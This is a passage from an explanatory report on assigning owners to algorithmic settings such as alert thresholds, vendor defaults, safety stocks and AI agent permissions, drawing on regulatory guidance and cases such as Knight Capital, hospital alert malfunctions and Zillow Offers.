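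Under the 2011 US guidance, a bank's inventory was to show the dates of completed and planned validation and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. An expiry date is stricter than a review date because a model can stay in use unnoticed if everyone forgets a review, whereas a model past its expiry date is visibly out of date. A specific party was also to maintain the firm-wide inventory, so the inventory itself had an owner. SR 26-2 reduces these details to "sufficient information to understand model risks".

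These documents contain less about handover. The 2011 guidance told banks to cover "continuity" when assigning roles, but didn't go into detail. OSFI's list of events that should prompt a review includes new data, changed parameters and poor performance, but not the owner's departure, even though the owner may be the only person who remembers why the bank chose a particular value.

These inventories also have one entry per model. Under a definition like the PRA's, the model's owner would by implication answer for its settings, but an entry for the model may not show what a threshold is for or who decided on it. An important setting probably deserves its own entry. For the hypothetical hospital that counted one missed case as 19 false alarms, it might look like this:

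| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Alert threshold for the ward risk score |
| Value and reason | 5%, because a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms |
| Owner | The head of acute medicine, by name |
| Next review | Six months after the last one |
| Review early if | Actual cases differ from predicted cases by more than 15%, or the vendor updates the score |
| Handover | The medical director owns the setting from the day the owner leaves until a successor signs for it |

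The early review would have caught the drift in the earlier example, where the model predicted 74 cases and the hospital found 60, a gap of 19%. It would also cause some unnecessary work, because with 1,000 patients, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 15% in roughly one review out of eight, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The line giving the reason for the threshold may be the most useful one for a new owner, who can then ask whether the threshold is still right without guessing where it came from.

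### Business units, developers and central functions

The owner named in the inventory could come from the business unit that uses the output, from the developers, or from a central function such as a risk department. These groups differ in what they know, what they want and what they can change.

The 2011 US guidance made business units generally responsible for the model risk from their strategies. The argument for this is that the unit benefits from the model and usually sees the results first, and its staff know how false alarms affect them. This argument is weaker when errors mainly hurt somebody else. For example, a lending team that earns bonuses on the number of loans it makes would probably want a lenient approval threshold, since the defaults come later and may be charged to another department's budget.

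Business units may also lack the technical knowledge to own an algorithm, or may not want to own it. Both problems came up at a panel on industrial uses of automated planning (software that works out sequences of actions), according to the conference notes from ICAPS (2022). Christina Burt of Fortescue Metals Group worked on software for mines that generate 4–5 billion US dollars a quarter, where automated planning could assign the haul trucks. She said that nobody wants to be personally responsible for a halt in production if the algorithm mishandles an unusual case. Mark Boddy of Adventium Labs argued that the people who own a planning problem don't know enough to design and maintain a reasonable model of it. In all the working examples he had heard of, planning experts were maintaining the system.

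These are the impressions of a few specialists. A planning model of a mine is also much harder to maintain than an alert threshold, which a head nurse can own without being able to build the model that produces the score. An organisation can also make ownership easier by choosing a simpler algorithm. Cédric Pralet of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA told the same panel that industrial users often prefer a method they can understand and adapt over a general-purpose black box, even if the method handles only a restricted problem.

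Developers, by contrast, understand the algorithm and can often change a setting the same day, but they know less about the consequences of its errors. They may also judge a system by its accuracy, which does not account for those consequences. The PRA and OSFI both allow the developer to be the owner. That seems reasonable for a technical setting such as a memory limit, but it is riskier for a threshold, particularly if the developers move to another project after launch.

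A central function can compare models across the organisation and notice when one model's output feeds into another. It also has less reason than the lending team to favour generous lending. However, it is far from the ward or branch where models are used, so it learns of problems later and may not understand them. The PRA notes that its usefulness also depends on its standing, including whether it can restrict a model's use. If a central team owned all the thresholds, it could no longer review them independently, which is the job organisations most need it for.

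The business unit is probably the best default owner of settings that trade one kind of error against another, because the consequences of errors are the hardest thing for anyone else to learn. The developers can advise the unit on what a change would do, and the central function can keep the inventory and hold the power to stop the system. Where the unit's incentives are poor, as with the lending team, the organisation can limit the range of settings the unit may choose from. The PRA's principles similarly have the board decide how much error it will tolerate and require the owner to keep the model within that limit.

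### Bought-in systems

Both US texts list "parameter values" among the things a bank might buy from a vendor, and apply the same principles to them as to the bank's own work. This includes the default settings supplied with a vendor's algorithm.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should document and justify whatever it customises, and investigate whether the vendor's data and assumptions suit its own situation. Together, these duties cover both the settings it changes and those it leaves alone. If hospitals had such a rule, Michigan Medicine would have needed a local reason for its sepsis threshold of 6, even though the value lay within Epic's suggested range.

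Responsibility stays with the buyer in Britain too. The PRA holds a bank's board and senior management ultimately responsible for model risk when they outsource, and it expects firms to monitor a vendor's model using their own outcomes. It treats a parent company much like a vendor. A subsidiary may rely on its parent's validation of a model only if it can show, among other things, that the data and assumptions suit its own use. According to the ICO, an organisation that buys an AI system is primarily responsible for being able to explain the system's decisions, and may need an additional model to do so. Mäntymäki and colleagues also want a designated person inside the organisation for each algorithm it buys.

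That person may know very little about how the algorithm works, because vendors often keep their code and data secret. The 2011 guidance suggested that a bank vary the inputs to see how the output changes, compare the results with another model's, and require the vendor to supply test results and clearly explain the model's limitations. To check a threshold, a hospital may only need to count true and false alerts, which it can do without seeing any code.

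An owner does not fully control a model bought from a vendor. If the vendor retrains it, the buyer's threshold may suddenly be wrong. OSFI asks institutions to track version updates for this sort of reason, but an owner can do so only if the vendor announces them, so it is worth requiring notice of changes in the contract. The vendor might also go out of business, so the 2011 guidance told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for losing the product.

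### Facebook's system for finding owners

Keeping owners' names up to date becomes a large task when an organisation has millions of assets. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a system Facebook used to suggest owners for its software assets. These include source-code files, data tables and configurations, which would cover many settings. Facebook had a few hundred types of asset, and its assets included many millions of files and millions of tables.

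Ownership also changed quickly. In one group of about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, Facebook recorded roughly 10,000 changes of owner over four months. Some of these changes came from an effort to fix the records, so the figure probably overstates the normal rate.

Ownesty relies mainly on logs that Facebook already kept for other purposes, such as a record of who had used an administrator's tool on a database. For many assets, simple rules can narrow the possible owners to a shortlist of 3 to 100. A machine-learning model, trained on earlier suggestions that people accepted or rejected, then assesses the candidates. The engineers favoured decision trees because people can follow them, and the recipient of a suggestion will want to know the reason for it. Someone might learn, for example, that they would have been the suggested owner if they had touched the file in the last two days.

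People did not always accept a suggestion that they own an asset. They could reject, delegate or escalate it, and Ahlgren and colleagues regard these decisions as partly social. Colleagues may disagree about who should own a data table even when they have the same facts, whereas everyone can agree whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Sometimes there was no good candidate because the most suitable person had left the team or the company. At other times several people were equally suitable, so each could easily suggest another. Facebook's standard processes used escalation to keep assets from ending up without an owner.

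An owner at Facebook could be an individual or a group, and could differ by purpose, with one owner reviewing code changes and another handling incidents. In practice, the most important kinds of owner were individuals and on-call rotations (teams whose members take turns to respond). A rotation makes sense for incidents because someone is always available to respond. It seems less suitable for setting a threshold, because the person on duty this week did not choose the current value and may be off duty when the results of a change appear.

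Ahlgren and colleagues do not report how often people rejected the suggestions, or whether assets with more suitable owners caused fewer problems. Logs are also better evidence of who knows an asset than of who has authority over it. If an engineer adjusts a fraud threshold every week on instructions from the payments team, the logs will record the engineer's name, although the payments team makes the decisions. A system like Ownesty is therefore more useful for finding someone who can maintain a setting than someone who should answer for its value.

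Ownesty's suggestions can also affect the data it learns from. People who accept or reject them start to rely on information that Ownesty has gathered, and their decisions then become its training examples. The engineers expected this to make the model drift.

### Owners for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and take actions on a user's behalf, such as sending emails or changing records. The US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

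OSFI made no such exclusion. It counts AI methods as models, and expects institutions to have ways of handling systems that autonomously make decisions or change their own parameters. A Canadian bank that classes an agent as a model will have to record an owner for it.

Singapore has issued advice specifically on AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026, with an emphasis on humans being "ultimately accountable". The framework is voluntary and applies whether an organisation builds its own agents or uses someone else's, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). In both cases, the organisation remains legally accountable for what the agents do.

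The framework covers ownership in its advice on identity, which recommends that an organisation be able to track each agent's behaviour individually and know who is accountable for it. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that each agent should have a supervisor who authorises its actions, and that this can be a human user or a department. Singapore, like Canada, therefore does not require a named individual.

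Authorising an agent's actions is also a different job from owning its settings. Suppose a sales manager starts a vendor-built agent with a system prompt written by the IT department. The manager authorises what the agent does but can't edit the prompt, and the vendor may replace the underlying model without asking either of them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes a framework under which organisations should define responsibilities internally and with vendors, and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. The inventory would need to list separate owners for the prompt, the agent's access to tools and approvals, unless the company gave all three to the manager.

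Handover is more urgent for an agent than for a data table, because an agent can go on acting after its supervisor has left. The simplest rule would be to suspend the agent until someone else takes responsibility. An agent that does something essential, such as passing urgent messages to hospital staff overnight, should have a deputy supervisor from the start, because suspending it could cause harm.

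## Settings that nobody owns

A threshold, a drug list or a stock level can lose its owner without anyone noticing. The system keeps running with the same setting, and the results may be fine for years. Problems start when conditions change and nobody is responsible for checking whether the setting still suits them.

### How a setting loses its owner

Often the owner leaves, and the organisation fills the job without telling the new person that they are now responsible for a threshold. When a team splits in two, each half may assume that the other took over the settings. The rapid changes of owner at Facebook suggest that a large company has to get many handovers right.

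Other settings never had an owner. A vendor's default takes effect at installation, and because nobody in the organisation chose it, nobody there may know that it can be changed. Retired features cause a similar problem. People stop using the feature and whoever maintained it moves on, but the code and the switch that activates it stay on the servers.

A setting with an attentive owner can also go wrong when another team changes a code or data field it relies on. The owner sees that the setting hasn't changed, and the other team doesn't know it exists. Leplat's steelworkers left a broken signal unrepaired in this kind of boundary area.

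Many of these failures go unnoticed because people rarely complain about what a system fails to do. A nurse will probably call the IT department after 50 false alerts in a shift, but can't tell when an alert that was due never came. A fault that costs money every second is much harder to miss, although even then the staff may not know where it comes from.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than 460 million dollars because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

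The fault was in a router, a program that took each customer's order, split it into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. One of the router's features, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was full. The trouble built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A flag, which is a yes-or-no setting, could still activate it.
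2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was full.
3. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, to start on 1 August. Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check.
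5. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began to send emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them.
6. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated the old Power Peg code, which went on sending small orders long after the customers' orders were full.

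The router was handling only 212 customer orders, but it sent more than 4 million orders, according to the SEC's press release (2013). Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so orders arriving there activated it too, and the losses grew faster.

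Knight also had a limit that might have contained the damage. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a position limit of 2 million dollars, but nobody had linked it to any control that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring tool. The tool didn't display the limits, so its users had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

### Ownership failures and deployment errors at Knight

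The missed server was a deployment error that the SEC believes a simple double-check could have caught. Any firm that installs software by hand will eventually make one like it. This one was so expensive because of the code already on the server. If somebody had been responsible for removing Power Peg in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to activate. If somebody had retested Power Peg in 2005 and repaired the counter, the eighth server would still have used the wrong feature on the 212 orders, but it would have stopped when each order was filled.

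| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Power Peg stayed on the servers after 2003 | Ownership: nobody had to remove or maintain a retired feature |
| Nobody retested it in 2005 | Ownership and testing |
| The new code reused the old flag | A design choice, dangerous because the old code was still there |
| A technician missed the eighth server | Deployment error |
| Nobody acted on 97 emails | Ownership: reading them was nobody's job |
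| The 2-million-dollar limit could not block orders | Ownership: nobody made sure that the limit worked |
| Staff removed the new code from the healthy servers | A mistake under pressure, with no procedure to guide them |

This division is an interpretation. The SEC describes missing controls and procedures but does not identify who, if anyone, was responsible for Power Peg. The October 2013 blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* ranks the failures similarly, with the untested 2005 change as the biggest and the missed server as perhaps the least egregious.

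The post also disputes the SEC's complaint that the router had too few checks of its own, on the grounds that code that only other code can call would not normally check its inputs again. That seems right about inputs, and checking them would not have helped anyway, because the 212 orders were valid when they reached the router. But the SEC's own example was a comparison between the orders leaving the router and those entering it, which would have exposed the fault quickly.

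Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated live price quotes from it on the Monday morning. The error cost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

Knight's formal reviews had the same weakness. A rule on market access required brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. In response, Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but nobody looked for risks that had no control. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. An inventory compiled this way is unlikely to include a feature that everybody stopped using years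 ago.

The unread emails raise a different problem, because the information existed and was sent to real people. *AI in Long-Term Care*, a framework for monitoring systems in care settings, states that a technically valid alert offers little protection if "no one owns the response". Sending a message to a group can make this worse, since each member may reasonably assume someone else is dealing with it.

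### Hospital alerts that stopped or misfired

Knight knew within minutes that something was wrong, but hospitals can take years to find out. Wright, Hickman and colleagues found this when they investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). They estimated how many alerts the system should have produced during each fault, based on its normal pattern before and after, and compared that with the actual number.

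| Alert | Cause | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the alert still used 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 alerts too many |
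| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | A drug classification service failed after a server restarted | 19 days | 69,592 alerts too many |

The number of patients affected was smaller, because the system can raise the same alert several times for one patient.

The amiodarone alert failed gradually. Patients who already took the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. Patients who started it after the code changed got no alert, but they wouldn't have qualified for one until they had taken the drug for a year. The fault therefore had no visible effect for the first 12 months, and after that the number of alerts slowly declined. One of the researchers found the fault by chance while demonstrating the system, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

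The lead alert stopped more abruptly. Someone had added two conditions to its rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, and left their values blank. The system treated a blank condition as false, so the alert never fired. Staff were supposed to log every edit, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened. Somebody eventually removed the two conditions, again without recording it, and the alerts resumed.

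Both faults that suppressed alerts lasted more than two years, while both that produced extra alerts ended within three weeks. Users had good reason to report the extra alerts, which during the upgrade fault included recommendations for a mammogram and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. Four cases at one hospital can't establish how common each type of fault is, but you would expect this difference in duration if a hospital relies on complaints to find faults.

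Brigham had a team that maintained the alert rules, and Wright and colleagues describe its processes and tools as advanced. But the people who changed the amiodarone code had no reliable way to warn that team, and nobody had the job of watching how often each alert fired. The lead alert should have fired about 208 times a day, and its shortfall stood out immediately when the researchers plotted the counts for all 201 active alerts. The amiodarone alert would have been harder to spot, since over the whole period it still fired about 70% as often as it should have.

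Users often knew about the malfunctions, but software developers and the hospital's patient safety leaders were mostly unaware of them and surprised by how often they happened. In terms of Leveson's control loop, the people with information had too little contact with the people with authority.

The researchers then surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, with 18 mentions each. Twelve respondents said somebody had accidentally switched a rule on or off. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites. Only nine respondents had found any through ongoing testing, and six through reports on how the alerts performed. Two were "very confident" that their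 processes would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached a user.

These officers answered an appeal on a mailing list, and those who had dealt with malfunctions may have been keener to reply. But hospitals that depend on user reports will miss many silent failures, so the true number of malfunctions could be higher than the survey suggests. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including updates to codes and faults at the time of upgrades, so the problem was not limited to Brigham, which had built its own record system.

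### Drug lists that change by themselves

Many alerts depend on a list of drugs, and the list can change without anyone editing it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults that arose because a drug can enter the body in more than one way, for example as a tablet or eye drops.

Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any. It identified existing treatment from a list of ingredients that included varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the organisation's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list. The alert then did not appear for smokers who used the spray, because the software counted it as treatment for smoking.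 One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked the list.

The list was correct when it was written, and nobody at the organisation did anything wrong in 2021. An owner who reviewed the list every year might have found the fault, but only if they knew about the new product. Wright and colleagues suggest an automatic notice whenever an existing drug becomes available in a new form, so that the owner would know when to review the list. They also recommend limiting such lists to forms that act on the whole body, even for drugs that have no other form yet.

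In another case, one setting applied to an entire record system. The organisation had configured its alert for patients receiving two similar drugs to ignore pairs given by different routes. This makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, which a patient can safely use together. But it also silenced the warning for patients taking one blood thinner by mouth and receiving another by injection, a combination that is likely to be inappropriate. The researchers argue for making this choice drug by drug. That would also make ownership easier, because a specialist in blood thinners can judge the setting for those drugs but could hardly take responsibility for a setting that covers every drug in the hospital.

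User comments revealed three of the nine faults, all of them alerts that appeared when they should not have. One user who was advised to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, a transplant drug, replied "cyclosporine is eye drops!" No users commented on the smoking alert that never appeared.

### Screening a hospital's alerts

Al Wahsh and colleagues examined six months of 2023 data on about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at work. Their search uncovered the Mayo Clinic alert that became a nuisance after the hospital relaxed its mask policy. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of those had a steady override rate of about 95%, and the rate for the other three had risen sharply.

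The team sorted the alerts in two ways. In one, they ranked the alerts by how often they fired and looked for sudden changes in the trend. In the other, they started with the people and places involved, such as nurses in one hospital's emergency department, and looked for the alerts that interrupted them most. Both methods identified the same alerts. The first was quicker and needed no knowledge of clinical work, but the second gave the team a better idea of whom to ask about the cause.

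The team took the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff. The panel could explain why staff overrode the eight steady alerts. For example, some alerts interrupted physicians before a pharmacist had finished an earlier step, and others existed to satisfy regulators, so the hospital could not just turn them off. But the panel was unfamiliar with the alert about isolation precautions, and the team had to assemble separate groups to find out why it existed. Many of the nurses who received the alert were new to the role and considered it outside their job.

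Mayo already had a committee that approved new alerts, and whoever proposed an alert had to report on its value soon after launch. After that, it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for keeping the alert useful. Al Wahsh and colleagues conclude that each alert needs an operational owner for as long as it is in use. They drew on one organisation's experience and did not compare alerts with and without owners.

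Their method is also better at finding noisy alerts than silent ones, because it starts from overrides and nobody can override an alert that never appears. To catch a fault like the one in Brigham's lead alert, a hospital would also need to check the bottom of the list for alerts that have stopped firing.

### Planning values in factories and shops

Manufacturers and retailers use software to decide what to order and when. The software relies on planning values such as the supplier's lead time (the wait between order and delivery), the order quantity and the safety stock (extra stock held in case demand is higher than expected). If a lead time is wrong, the software will consistently calculate the wrong orders.

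Companies don't seem to check these values often. *A longitudinal study of material planning applications in manufacturing companies* draws on surveys of Swedish manufacturers from 1993, 1999 and 2005. Companies commonly set order quantities and safety stocks by judgement and experience, and reviewed their planning values relatively rarely. Over the same years they ran their planning more often, until daily planning became typical. A company could therefore recalculate its orders daily using a lead time that someone had entered years earlier.

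Some evidence suggests that reviews matter. In *Inventory management practices and their implications on perceived planning performance*, Jonsson analysed survey answers from 153 manufacturing and 53 distribution companies. For companies that calculate purchases from their production plans, how they set safety stocks and lead times, and how often they reviewed them, were very important to planning performance. But the companies rated their own performance, and people who review these values carefully may also think better of the results.

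Unclear responsibility appears to be a large part of the problem. Hedvall, Forslund and Mattsson (2023), in *Exploring challenges in dimensioning safety buffers*, interviewed 20 people at six large companies about how they decide the size of their reserves of stock, time and capacity. They identified ten difficulties, which the companies then rated. The companies gave difficulties with responsibilities the highest ratings for impact, ahead of difficulties with calculation methods and data, although most research on safety stock is about better calculations. The sample is small, though, and all six companies had joined a long-running research project on the subject, so they may have been more aware of such problems than most.

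The planners who use the software are often badly placed to own its settings. Wiers and de Kok (2018), in *Designing, Selecting, Implementing and Using APS Systems*, a textbook on planning software, describe planners who work under time pressure on plans that may be out of date by the next day. For them, replanning matters more than the original plan. Employers typically haven't selected or trained them specifically for the job, and most don't hold them in high esteem. A planner who sees a shortage coming will probably phone the supplier and rush an order through. That override deals with the immediate shortage but leaves the safety stock setting unchanged.

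### A safety stock left alone

A small calculation shows how much an unreviewed value can matter. Suppose a retailer sets the safety stock for one product with a standard formula:

Safety stock = z × σ × √L

Here σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, which measures how much demand varies from day to day, and L is the lead time in days. The retailer chooses z according to how much protection it wants. If demand follows a normal distribution, each day's demand is independent of the last and the lead time is constant, a z of 1.65 gives about a 95% chance of not running out between deliveries.

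With a deviation of 40 units and a lead time of 4 days, the safety stock is 1.65 × 40 × 2 = 132 units. Somebody enters 132 into the system and moves to another job. Later, demand becomes more erratic and the deviation rises to 60. The 132 units now give a z of only 132 / (60 × 2) = 1.1.

| Daily deviation | Stock needed for 95% | z with 132 units | Chance of no stockout per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
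| 40 (as planned) | 132 | 1.65 | 95% |
| 60 | 198 | 1.1 | 86% |
| 20 | 66 | 3.3 | Over 99.9% |

The product now runs out in about one cycle in seven instead of one in 20. With weekly deliveries, the retailer can expect roughly two stockouts in three months, up from fewer than one. A shop manager could easily put this down to bad luck. The increase would be much clearer in a report on 1,000 similar products, where stockouts per cycle would rise from about 50 to 136, but someone has to be responsible for reading that report.

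If demand becomes steadier instead, the retailer holds twice the safety stock it needs. No customer will complain about that, and the cost is spread across storage and tied-up cash. Hedvall and colleagues recommend that companies measure how much of their safety buffers they use, which would reveal the waste.

A wrong lead time can do more damage than a wrong deviation. Suppose average demand is 100 units a day and the retailer reorders when stock falls to 532 units, which is four days of average demand plus the safety stock. If demand stays the same but the supplier starts to take five days and nobody updates the system, average demand before delivery is 500 units, leaving 32 to cover the variation. The chance of avoiding a stockout falls to about 64%.

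Software could update the deviation and the lead time from recent sales and deliveries. But as with a recalibrated risk score, somebody would still have to decide how often the retailer is willing to run out. At the new deviation of 60, the retailer needs about 280 units for a 99% chance of avoiding a stockout and about 154 for a 90% chance. A sales manager and a finance director could easily disagree about which chance to choose.

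## Settings that several parties dispute

A sales manager who wants full shelves and a finance director who wants less cash tied up in stock can disagree about how much safety stock to hold without either being wrong. Checking the formula won't settle the disagreement, because they care about different costs. Alert thresholds cause the same kind of dispute, and a small example is enough to show what each side could lose.

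### Two departments and one threshold

The hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients chose a 5% threshold because it judged a missed case to be as bad as 19 false alarms. Suppose a second department has the same mix of patients but more nurses at the bedside, who would usually soon spot a deteriorating patient the software had missed. This department judges a missed case to be only as bad as 4 false alarms. It therefore wants a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, under the threshold rule, but the software allows only one threshold for both departments.

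| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Misses | Cost to the first department (miss = 19) | Cost to the second department (miss = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 14 | 506 | 296 |
| 8% | 240 | 14 | 506 | 296 |
| 12.5% | 60 | 34 | 706 | 196 |
| 20% | 60 | 34 | 706 | 196 |

A manager trying to settle the dispute might set the threshold at the midpoint, 12.5%. But no patient's risk lies between 10% and 40%, so 12.5% produces exactly the same alerts as 20%, and the second department gets everything it asked for. The manager could instead average the two cost ratios, 19 and 4. The result is 11.5, which gives a threshold of 8%, and the first department gets everything it asked for. Both methods sound fair, but the choice between them determines which department gets its way.

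With real scores, a midpoint would usually give each side some of what it wants, though not necessarily half. The departments would do better to compare the alerts each threshold would raise than to haggle over the number.

Moving from 5% to 20% leaves the first department worse off by 200 and the second better off by only 100. If a false alarm does the same harm in both departments, the hospital as a whole is better off at 5%. If it does more than twice as much harm in the second department, the hospital is better off at 20%. The departments may disagree about how these harms compare.

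### When nobody may decide

The software needs a threshold even while the parties disagree, and without a rule about who decides, the value tends to depend on who fears blame. A missed case leads to an investigation, and the investigators will find the threshold and the person who raised it. The 180 extra false alarms at the lower threshold are spread over many shifts, and nobody investigates how much they tire the nurses. The threshold therefore tends to drift down, regardless of which setting does more harm. In a business where managers get the blame for lost sales, settings could drift towards more risk instead.

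If two departments disagree about an alert threshold and both can edit it, each may keep changing it back, so neither value lasts long enough for anyone to measure its results. If only one can edit it, the other will probably work around it, for example by ignoring the alerts or keeping its own list of patients to watch. Staff then no longer follow the official threshold, and counts of alerts become hard to interpret.

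Deadlock over a threshold is less visible than neglect, because everyone has an opinion about what the threshold should be. But if nobody can change it, the effect is much the same as if it had no owner.

### Alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Some of this has happened at Brigham and Women's, the Boston hospital where an alert about lead tests once stopped for 850 days. Between September 2023 and March 2024, Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people there about pop-up alerts (*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, 2026). Fifteen were clinicians who receive the alerts, mostly trainee doctors. Four sat on the committees that approve alerts, two were clinical leads who help design them, and one worked in the information systems team that builds and maintains them. By then, outside vendors supplied most of the hospital's alerts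 in a bundle, without ranking them by how critical they were.

The committee members said the balance was "heavy toward over alerting". They attributed this mainly to quality and safety leaders, who worried that if an alert failed to appear, the hospital would face a safety incident or a citation from its accreditor. One committee member found the underlying distrust of clinicians "very frustrating", so the committees were not united behind the policy they were carrying out. Cost also mattered, since a pop-up was a cheaper way to get patients' medication lists checked properly than hiring and training pharmacy technicians.

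The groups also defined a successful alert differently. The information systems administration considered an alert successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information, while the clinicians wanted it to change what they did for the patient. The administration's test is little more than a check for software errors, so an alert that everybody dismisses can pass it. Khan and Schnipper say that earlier interview research on such alerts had not reported this difference.

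The clinicians accepted false alarms for serious conditions and said the system should miss very few cases of sepsis. But they rated the existing sepsis alerts as almost universally unhelpful, because the alerts were rarely accurate and rarely gave them new information. Changing the threshold would not make the alerts both sensitive enough and useful. The system would need better information, such as whether a doctor had already ordered the relevant blood tests.

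The hospital took months to change an alert. Each month, its information systems team reviewed alerts that clinicians accepted 1% of the time or less, and took some back to the committees that had approved them. These committees were often reluctant to give up alerts they had recommended. The hospital retired zero to two of its thousands of alerts a month. Even at two a month, retiring 1,000 would take about 40 years. Clinicians overrode most alerts, whether or not they were appropriate, which each could do without permission.

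No group had the sole job of improving alerts. The information systems member described taking a question to a committee that met a month later, which might then send it to another committee or to the chief medical officer's staff. Each group had a sensible concern, such as preventing a repeat of an accident or getting through a shift without pointless interruptions, but none was in a position to weigh these concerns against each other.

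The study is good evidence that these disagreements exist at Brigham but weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere, because it covered one hospital and all the alert users came from one department. About 444 clinicians received the first invitation by email and four accepted; the other 11 were suggested by colleagues. People with strong feelings about alerts may have been more willing to talk, and an attending physician conducted the interviews, which could have influenced what trainees said. The evidence on delays is even weaker, because much of it comes from the single information systems member.

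### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, used algorithms to price homes that it bought, repaired and resold through its Zillow Offers business. A higher offer is more likely to win the home but also more likely to lose the company money on the resale. People responsible for buying more homes and people responsible for pricing them accurately can therefore want different offers for the same house.

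Much of the public information about who adjusted Zillow's offers comes from investors who sued the company, and their claims remain allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington restated their account in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). According to the investors, an algorithm originally produced the offers with input from specialist pricing analysts. Zillow was aiming for 5,000 purchases a month and had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021. It then allegedly started "Project Ketchup", in which purchasing managers added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. The court's earlier order, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), describes a program launched in some markets in February 2021 that based initial offers on Zillow's public price estimate, without a pricing expert.

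The investors' own complaint, published by their law firm Kessler Topaz, includes a reason for the overlays, alleging that Zillow's leaders thought the model was pricing homes too low for the market at the time. The leaders could have been right about that and still have chosen a poor remedy.

In December 2022 the court let most of the investors' case against Zillow go ahead, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*. It held that Zillow's statements about its algorithms were potentially misleading, because the company was allegedly applying overlays that people had decided on. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the overlays caused Zillow's losses. The 2024 order allowing investors to sue as a group doesn't settle the facts either. Zillow appealed in October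 2024, and the case was on hold during the appeal, according to Kessler Topaz. When Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the business, it said house prices had been too hard to forecast.

If the investors are right, the overlays were a new setting on top of the algorithm. Unlike an override, a percentage that is systematically added to a class of offers changes all of them, so it needs its own owner. It can also hide a problem from anyone who checks only the model, because the algorithm's forecasts might match resale prices well even if the company overpaid for every house. Only comparing resale prices with the actual offers would reveal this.

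### The UK's liver allocation score

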